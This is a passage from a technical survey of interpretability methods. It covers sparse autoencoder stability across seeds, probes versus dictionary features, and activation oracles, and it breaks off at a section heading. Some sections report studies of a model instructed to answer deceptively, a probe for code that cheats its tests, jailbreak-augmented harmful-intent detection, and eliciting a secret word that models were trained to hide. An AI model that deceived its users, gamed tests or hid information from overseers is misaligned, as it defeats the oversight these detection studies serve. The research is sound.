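The matrix W, the constants b and c, and the directions d₁, d₂, … are all learned. The directions normally have length 1. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero and never lets one go negative. Training minimises the average over many activations of

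‖h − ĥ‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes many of them to zero. The original SAEs use this penalty with ReLU. The newer TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, where k is often 64.

The seed sets the directions the SAE starts from. The loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and different starting points can lead to different minima. Some of the differences between SAEs are trivial, because two SAEs can learn identical features but number them differently. Comparing two SAEs therefore requires matching their features first.

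### Counting shared features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

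1. Pair each feature in the first SAE with a different feature in the second, so that the average cosine between decoder directions is as high as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
2. Do the same with the encoder's vectors.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared between the two training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the others.

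Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well when the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was nearly perpendicular to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE would have had no sign that the first feature existed.

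Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose when they trained it for longer. On GPT-2, SAEs with the penalty on strengths shared more features than TopK SAEs did.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that a model's vectors are built from a definite set of features, and that a dictionary of limited size learns the most common ones first. To test this, they trained dictionaries of increasing size on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, about 70% had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features, and common features were more likely to have one. On this view, most disagreement between runs concerns rare features. An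 SAE is trained on fewer examples of a rare feature, so some of this disagreement could be ordinary estimation error.

More training reduces this disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9 and finds that overlap between seeds rises with training, to 19.8% after 200 million activations, so a match rate partly measures how long the SAEs trained. When two runs started from identical directions but saw the data in a different order, only 30.0% of their features matched by the end. More training doesn't seem to remove the disagreement entirely. In an experiment on GPT-2 that extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%.

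### How matching can mislead

A low match rate can also come from the way of counting. Suppose activations have only three entries, and one SAE learns the three axes:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1).

A second SAE learns

b₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, b₂ = (2, −1, 2)/3, b₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These directions also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so combinations of either set can produce every possible activation. The highest cosine between an a and a b is 2/3, or about 0.67. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.66 therefore changes the number of features the two dictionaries share from none to all three.

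In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. A pair with a cosine of 0.67 would therefore be closely related, but the count does not distinguish it from an unrelated pair.

Whether one of the two sets is better depends on the activations. If every activation lies along one of the axes, the first dictionary needs only one active feature to represent it. The second needs all three, because a₁ = ⅔b₁ + ⅔b₂ − ⅓b₃, and an SAE can't produce the negative strength. The axes therefore give the sparser representation. If activations are spread evenly in all directions, neither set is better, and the seed determines which one the SAE learns.

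One can instead compare subspaces, meaning everything that each group of directions can produce in combination. The two subspaces here are identical, but any three independent directions would have given the same result. So would almost any complete SAE dictionary, because it has many more directions than the activation has entries. The comparison is therefore informative only for groups that leave out much of the space.

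### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting directions. For each feature of one SAE they calculated

reappearance rate = share of the other 95 SAEs with a direction at a cosine of 0.7 or more.

They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. In their main setting, about 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the stable share fell from 68% to 51% in one layer of Gemma 2 but rose from 34% to 39% in an early layer of GPT-2.

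To compare the importance of stable and unstable features, the researchers set the strengths of randomly chosen features to zero and passed the rebuilt activation back to GPT-2. Unstable features were active at only 0.18% of token positions, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still damaged both the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features often detected fragments of spelling, such as words beginning with "wr", while stable ones more often detected phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to".

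The unstable directions were concentrated rather than scattered at random. They effectively occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable directions. The main directions of the unstable group in one SAE also described the unstable groups in other SAEs nearly as well as the group they came from. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often find the same region but divide it differently, as in the three-dimensional example.

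Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on 32-dimensional artificial activations built from 100 known features. Eighty of these pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the directions they learned for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. It is less clear that crowding explains the results in GPT-2, because 60 per cent of 768 dimensions is about 460, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable features may have other causes.

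### The most important features in GPT-2

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They zeroed one feature at a time in the rebuilt activation and ranked the features by how much the model's loss increased. Of the 50 most important features in GPT-2, an average of 47 had no match in another run. For 50 features chosen at random, the figure was about 27.

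They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that language models produce at a few token positions, often the first. These values attract attention from other positions. In the middle layers of GPT-2, they put about 97% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE therefore has to rebuild that direction accurately, and a TopK SAE can do so in infinitely many ways.

Call the dominant direction v, and let u be any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE could learn the features

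d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u
d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u.

Their sum is 0.4v, so giving each a strength of 2.5a rebuilds the activation av exactly. Another run could replace u with a different perpendicular direction and rebuild the activation equally well, but its features would then have cosines of only 0.04 with those from the first run.

The example also shows why such features look important. Removing both leaves a squared error of a², because av is missing. Removing only one leaves an error of 6.25a², because nothing cancels the other's large component along u. Delisle and Tan confirmed this effect in GPT-2 and three other models, where removing just the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to v caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

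Their remedy is to subtract the component along v before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstructed activation afterwards. In the models that had shown the problem, this raised the proportion of recurring features among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, including from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2. The proportion across whole dictionaries hardly changed in most models and was still only 44–68%. Removing v therefore corrects the ranking of features but leaves most seed dependence in place.

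### Reconciling the two findings

Both teams mainly used TopK SAEs with 64 active features, and both studied a middle layer of GPT-2. They differed in most other respects:

| | Gerasimov and colleagues | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | mainly GPT-2, with some checks on Pythia and Gemma 2 | ten models from five families |
| Features per dictionary, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 3,072 |
| Training data | 1 billion activations from web pages | 5 million activations from Wikipedia, reused |
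| How they removed features | random groups | one at a time |
| What they compared | stable and unstable groups | the top 50 and the whole dictionary |

They measured importance differently, which explains much of the conflict. Random groups show the typical effect of a stable or unstable feature, while a top-50 list consists of extreme cases. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features tend to recur more often, although the rank correlation was only 0.11 to 0.19. In GPT-2, the reversal is confined to the top of the list. Features recurred 5.5% of the time in the top 50 and 60.1% of the time in the top 300, which implies a rate of about 71% for those ranked 51 to 300, compared with an average of 47% for the dictionary.

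The features that rebuild v are also few. Delisle and Tan found about 65 in GPT-2, and doubling the dictionary size did not increase the number. If the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues contained as many, these features would make up about 4% of the unstable ones, and their effect could easily disappear in an average over random groups.

There may have been fewer, because the strength of the dominant direction depends on the training texts. Delisle and Tan cut their texts to at most 128 tokens, which makes first tokens common. In Pythia-160M, the dominant direction accounted for 88% of the variance in texts of that length but 33% in texts of 2,049 tokens. When they ignored the first position while ranking GPT-2's features, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

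The result also depends on setting strengths to zero. Delisle and Tan tried replacing each nonzero strength with another value typical of the same feature instead. When they ranked features this way, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, even with the dominant direction left in. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so zeroing can't be the whole explanation.

The effects of SAE type and model are consistent with both papers. Delisle and Tan found that 95–100% of the top 50 features recurred in every model where they tested SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strengths, and Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable features in SAEs of this type. The two Gemma models, whose dominant direction is weaker, never showed the problem.

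So the findings are largely compatible. Unstable features usually matter little, but in some models a few dozen appear to matter a lot because they cancel one another. Ranking the features from Gerasimov and colleagues one at a time would test this directly.

The shared-subspace explanation is less certain for these few dozen features. All runs agree on v, a one-dimensional subspace, but the parts of the features perpendicular to v can be arbitrary. Delisle and Tan compared the runs' subspaces for a larger group of features that lean towards v. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-2 scored 0.68, against 0.59 expected by chance, and Pythia-6.9B scored 0.27, against 0.03. This suggests that the runs agree on more than v, but far from completely.

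The dominant direction is a property of the model, since deleting it from GPT-2's activations raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73. But the features an SAE uses to reconstruct it are artifacts of the TopK loss and the seed.

### Ways to make dictionaries more stable

The simplest remedy is to bring back the penalty on strengths. In the example above, the two slanted features need a total strength of 5a to rebuild av, while a single feature along v needs only a, so a penalty favours the single feature. Adding a small penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The share for the whole dictionary rose less, from 46% to 57%. Accuracy falls more when SAEs rely on the penalty alone, as the original type does. Gerasimov and colleagues report that these explained 83.3% of the variance with 62 active features, compared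 with 89.2% for TopK SAEs with 64.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that had recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs to get one. Some of the chosen features also became less stable during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

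Other remedies constrain the SAE's weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and reports that aligning them makes runs more similar. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of working features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that a smaller SAE without the penalty might learn similar features.

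Archetypal SAEs require every direction to be built from examples in the training data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that their reported stability came from starting every run with the same directions, which a clustering method had computed from the data, rather than from this constraint. An ordinary SAE given the same start was more stable than the archetypal one. On Pythia-160M, the measured distance between runs was 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.112 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the shared start makes this distance zero before training begins.

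### Whether stable features are more faithful

Agreement between runs is evidence about the model only if the runs could have disagreed. Starting both runs from the same initialization makes features recur, but it provides no evidence that they are the right ones. In the extreme case, two runs with the same seed and data order would agree perfectly whatever the SAE had learned.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue for using stability as a guide. On artificial data with known features, agreement between runs reliably indicated how well the SAEs had recovered those features. They also report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. This is an average similarity between paired features, so it doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30% of features pass a threshold.

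Stable features could still mix several concepts. In a 4,096-feature dictionary that Peng and colleagues examined, one feature responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. In their largest dictionary, separate features cover these meanings. If a small dictionary has room for only one feature for all of them, every run may learn the same mixed feature. When smaller dictionaries share more features between runs, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, choosing the most stable dictionary could mean choosing one too small to separate the concepts.

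Training an SAE to match the model's behaviour more directly can make its features less stable across seeds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Braun and colleagues in which SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output learned different features with different seeds, while SAEs trained to rebuild activations were stable. Apparently, many different dictionaries can preserve the same output.

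Interventions provide some evidence that the two properties go together. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features selected from the top 50. An edit succeeded only if it worked when the subject of the sentence changed between singular and plural, and did nothing when only another noun changed. Edits never succeeded in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B with the original ranking. When Delisle and Tan excluded features that lean towards the dominant direction, edits succeeded 9.0% of the time in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Edits transferred to the matching features of another run worked about equally well. But in Pythia-160M, edits failed with either ranking, although the new top 50 recurred 87% of the time.

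## Probes and sparse dictionaries searching for the same concept

A researcher who wants to know how a model represents truth or harmful intent can train a probe on labelled examples or look for a matching feature in a sparse dictionary. The two methods often find dissimilar directions, even though they search the same activations.

Either method can also find information that a model contains but does not use. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties that probes had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor indicator of how much the model depended on it.

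### A truth probe split into dictionary features

Tiwari and colleagues examined this gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model with 9 billion weights. They gave it factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". For their probe, they computed Bürger and colleagues' truth direction at layer 20 by regressing the activations on two labels (whether the statement was true and whether it was negated) and keeping the part that tracked truth.

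The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

They avoided logistic regression because the direction it found depended too much on how heavily they penalised large weights. Training accuracy was at least 98% with either a heavy penalty or none. But when they listed the 30 dictionary features that mattered most to each of these two probes, only 7% of the features on either list were on both, so there is no definite set of features that such a probe relies on.

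If w is the probe's direction and an SAE approximates an activation h as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + ….

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways:

- Alignment with the probe: |w·dᵢ|.
- Gradient of the answer: the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|, where M = logit(True) − logit(False).

| Features taken from each ranking | Features in both | Expected by chance |
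|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.4 |

So only about 12% of the top features were the same, though that is far above chance. The rank correlation across the dictionary was 0.10.

They then ablated groups of features by subtracting each feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation. Removing 16 shared features, which ranked highly in both rankings, changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply made it incoherent.

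The size of the advantage is less certain. Removing 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The gap was also much narrower when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with the shared features changing 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

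The ablation did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, while 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This roughly twentyfold difference is partly because the model initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The shared features do support answering "True", but the bias is roughly threefold, since the ablation changed about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers.

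### What the probe adds

The shared features might owe their effect entirely to the gradient ranking, in which case the probe would add nothing. Tiwari and colleagues checked this by ablating the top gradient features on their own. They also tested a set chosen by a learned mask, which selects the features that best reproduce the probe's score. Each set had 16 features:

| What they removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
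|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| Top features by alignment | 6.1% | 16% |
| Top features by gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The shared features had about twice the effect of the top features from either ranking, so the probe contributed something. However, neither ranking considers how strongly a feature activates. Removing feature i changes M by roughly fᵢ · ∂M/∂fᵢ, the feature's activation times its gradient (gradient times input). Removing a feature with a gradient of 10 and a typical activation of 0.01 therefore changes M less than removing one with a gradient of 1 and an activation of 2. The experiment did not include a ranking by this product, which might have matched the shared features without the probe.

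The mask takes activity into account because it uses each feature's contribution to the probe's score, fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Although it uses no gradients, the features it selects, which contribute most to that score, changed the most answers. They had nearly as much effect as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1% of answers. The experiment therefore mainly contrasts a feature's alignment with the probe and its contribution to the probe's score. The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, suggests a bigger gap between decodability and causality than the paper found, because this probe's direction does affect the model's answers.

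The shared features are harder to explain. Ablating them shifted the probe's score by only 5% but changed 12% of the answers. Ablating a feature removes everything along dᵢ, including the part perpendicular to the probe's direction, so much of the effect on the answers probably doesn't involve the truth direction.

### Information outside the dictionary

These ablations can remove only what the SAE captures. The SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real activations, and the squared error was 21%. The ablations left that error in place, so later layers could still use any truth information it contained.

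How much the SAE's reconstruction error matters depends on the probe. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a probe for code that cheats on its tests, in a different model, Qwen3-8B. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the real activations, of which the rebuilt activations accounted for 1.00 and the SAE's error for 2.84, or 74%. Ablating the 50 features that the mask chose changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on rebuilt activations but only 2.1% on real ones. They concluded that they could not use this dictionary to study that probe.

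A high average similarity doesn't rule out the same problem for the truth probe. A single direction may account for little of an activation, so an SAE can reconstruct the activation well and still lose most of the information along that direction. One should check how much of the probe's signal survives the reconstruction.

The list of features also depends on the SAE's seed, so the 12% overlap describes one probe, one dictionary and one ranking method.

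### Probes built on dictionary features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes and sparse dictionaries as classifiers in a larger set of experiments. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each example, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

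Ordinary probes used the raw activations, while dictionary probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The researchers hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading ones.

One experiment simulated a practitioner who tried several classifiers and kept the one with the best AUC on validation data. The practitioner started with five standard types, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The experiment tested whether adding dictionary probes to these options improved results on new examples. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

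Kantamneni and colleagues expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. Dictionaries gave no meaningful advantage under any of these conditions. Logistic regression also did better than dictionaries overall on eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

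In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied one practical task, detecting whether a user wants something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. They added jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, to some harmful prompts. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to rewrite the text in capitals. The jailbreaks and rewordings in the test set did not appear in training.

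A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect even on new kinds of prompts. The best single dictionary feature did worse. Combinations of five or more features closed most of the gap and were also nearly perfect on prompts like those used in training. But they lost more accuracy on the new kinds of prompts than the linear probe did, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

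The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionary, because Smith and colleagues had used it to improve the data. One of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before training the final probes, so the ordinary probe couldn't learn them either. They might have found the clues without the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, and an ordinary probe revealed it too.

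Other researchers have reported small advantages for dictionary probes. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one on a biology task when they took each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets. Dictionary probes were best on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when those probes used only the last token. But the ordinary probes in that comparison used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the dictionary probes' share fell to 8.7%.

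*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing all the differences between such studies to how they combine tokens, because the studies also differ in the features they select, the classifier they train and the baseline they use. Much of the conflict is therefore only apparent, since a dictionary probe can beat a weak baseline in one study and lose to a stronger one in another.

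### Could a perfect dictionary still lose?

Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed that such results expose a weakness of SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable features, he would not necessarily expect a classifier built on a few of those features to work much better on new data than an ordinary probe. He thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that a negative result would count against using interpretability in general for this purpose. He would consider the test fairer if a person used their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use.

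Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar concession. They acknowledge that even the model's true features might help a probe only mildly.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative reports, replied that he had lost confidence in SAEs for several reasons, including the probing results, failures on other tasks, and known defects of the dictionaries. He would have been content with dictionary probes that were slightly worse than ordinary ones, but he argued that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAE is poor. If the aim is to detect harmful intent and ordinary probes do it better, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

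Marks is right that the logic has a gap, but in some cases a perfect dictionary would clearly win. Suppose activations have two entries, and three concepts have the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (−1, −1).

In the training data, concept 1 always occurs with concept 2, giving the activation (1, 1). The examples without concept 1 contain concepts 2 and 3, giving (−1, 0). The mass-mean probe for concept 1 is the difference between these activations, (2, 1), with a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two classes' scores. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, the activation is (0, −1) and the probe's score is −1, so it wrongly classifies concept 1 as absent. Someone who knows the three directions can still identify concept 1, because d₁ + d₃ is the only combination of two concepts with positive strengths that produces (0, −1).

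*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical results for a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. A nonlinear method needs activations with about 920 entries to recover the active concepts, while a linear one needs about 20,000, far more than the few thousand that language models typically have. In the paper's tests on artificial data, a method that searched for the best combination of directions for each activation recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it had the true directions, even when the concepts appeared in new combinations. SAEs failed because many of the directions they learned were wrong, and the search method still did worse with those directions than with the true ones.

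So on artificial data a perfect dictionary passes a test of this kind, and ordinary SAEs fail it because of flaws in the SAEs themselves. The evidence from real models is less direct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that their better search method was the only unsupervised one to beat probes on raw activations in Pythia-70M, and that it outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested with Gemma-2-2B. But the method used a learned dictionary, because nobody knows a real model's true directions. These results therefore don't show how a perfect dictionary would perform.

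Marks's claim that sparse probing doesn't test whether a dictionary is a good decomposition is probably too strong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones generally scored better on sparse probing, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 for concepts that the dictionaries had room to represent.

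The test becomes too easy with 16 features. Nearly all the SAEs classified single concepts with over 99% accuracy, although their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79 with the true ones. An SAE can therefore do very well on examples like the training data without having the right directions. This may explain why classifiers for harmful intent built on several dictionary features were nearly perfect until the prompts changed.

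### Separating one concept from another

A method that detects a concept may also respond to other concepts. Testing this requires sentences with several known properties. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences from a simple grammar and labelled each one for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

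Each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. To compare the probes with the SAEs, Mueller and colleagues found the dictionary feature that correlated most strongly with each concept. The probes' scores correlated considerably better with the labels than those features did, until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9.

The dictionary features had a different weakness. Most responded to only one of the four concepts, but individually they were incomplete detectors because each concept was spread across many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving.

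Interventions gave a less favourable picture. The researchers set the best feature for one concept to five times its usual maximum and used probes at the last layer to measure how much every concept changed. They defined

selectivity = change in the intended concept / total change in the other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and SAE types. A value of 0.25 means the unintended changes, spread over several properties, added up to four times the intended one. Changing a feature that detects only one concept can therefore still affect many others.

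When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The unintended effects must therefore have come from the individual features, not from interference between them. The very strong intervention may have caused some of these effects by pushing the model into unusual states. The last-layer probes that measured the changes had been trained on the model's normal activations, so they could also have relied on correlated cues.

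Mueller and colleagues link their result to work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that detect a concept in a text are almost never the ones that control whether the model writes about it. A probe could then find the features that detect a concept while a gradient finds those that produce an answer, and neither would be wrong. That may explain part of the low overlap in the truth experiment.

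Probes don't necessarily control a concept better than SAEs do. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used both to try to make four language models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. The logit lens, which relies on the directions the model itself uses to turn activations into output tokens, usually worked better than either. The test suited it, because success meant producing particular words. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than all three methods. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned misleading correlations and that many SAE features had inaccurate labels.

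### Why a probe may find a concept that a dictionary lacks

When a probe detects a concept and no dictionary feature matches it, the dictionary may have missed the concept, the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies it, or the model may have no single unit for it. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary misses the concept | A better dictionary for the same activations has a matching feature, or much of the probe's signal lies in the SAE's error |
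| The probe relies on a correlate | The probe fails when the concept and the correlate come apart |
| The model has no single unit for the concept | Good dictionaries keep dividing it into the same parts, which can change independently |

Dictionaries miss some of what a model represents. Most of the signal for the cheating-code probe was in the SAE's error, and Smith and colleagues got a better single feature for harmful intent by training an SAE on chat conversations, without changing the model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations in which every concept has exactly one direction. No type of SAE tested recovered the concepts perfectly, and the SAEs did poorly as probes, as they do on language models. Poor results from a dictionary are therefore not enough to show that a model lacks a single unit for a concept.

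Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase. It is hard to tell whether the SAE missed a feature for the phrase's meaning or the model represents the English and French phrases separately. If a probe trained only on English also worked well in French, a missing feature would be more likely, because the model would have a signal common to both languages.

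Probes can rely on correlates of a concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Some probes were almost always wrong, which suggests that they had learned a cue that predicted the opposite label in the new data. Smith and colleagues' probes still worked on a different dataset, possibly because their training prompts included jailbreaks and lacked the most obvious formatting clues.

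Wrong labels can also mislead a probe. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar. Relabeling the sentences by a vote of three language models changed about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, because the SAE had learned without labels and logistic regression had learned from the faulty ones. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse where the original labels were right.

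Evidence that a concept has no single unit is harder to obtain. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a probe that predicts errors in estimating a neutrino's direction, with an AUC of 0.925. No individual dictionary feature passed the researchers' tests for these errors. The errors could well depend on several properties of a detection, so a single feature would be surprising. But the result would be the same if a single feature existed and the SAE had missed it. The ten or so features per concept in the experiments of Mueller and colleagues are also ambiguous, because SAEs can split a concept that the model represents as one direction into several features.

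A model may also have a concept similar but not identical to the one in the labels. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes failed on "black" but succeeded on "mine". A reader of the DeepMind report suggested that the SAE might likewise have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which need not match the benchmark's definition. The reader proposed testing whether dictionary features can predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request, instead of how people labelled the prompt.

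For harmful intent, a correlate seems the least likely explanation, because the ordinary probe kept working on new sources and new jailbreaks. A faulty dictionary and a concept with several parts are harder to tell apart, and Smith and colleagues suspect more than one cause. One could train several dictionaries with different seeds and sizes and see whether the same few features keep replacing the missing one. If they did, and if changing each of them affected a different aspect of the model's refusals, harmful intent would probably be a combination of concepts in the model. If the features varied from run to run while the probe's direction stayed the same, the dictionaries would more likely be at fault.

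## Learned explainers checked against other methods

A learned explainer can describe a concept without the labelled examples that a probe needs or the matching feature that a dictionary needs. It can describe anything that words can express, including things the model never computed. Researchers have therefore compared explainers' output with the input text, with probes and with the effects of interventions.

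### How activation oracles work

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned by training a small set of extra weights. Karvonen and colleagues use it in three steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and store its activations at one layer, say for three tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
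3. Run the oracle on this prompt, adding one stored activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, just after its second layer.

The addition follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

which rescales v to the length of h. The training questions ask what instructions the target model had received, whether a text has some property, and which words come just before or after the stored activations. Researchers can look up all these answers in the text.

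The tests were harder. In one, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

### How natural language autoencoders work

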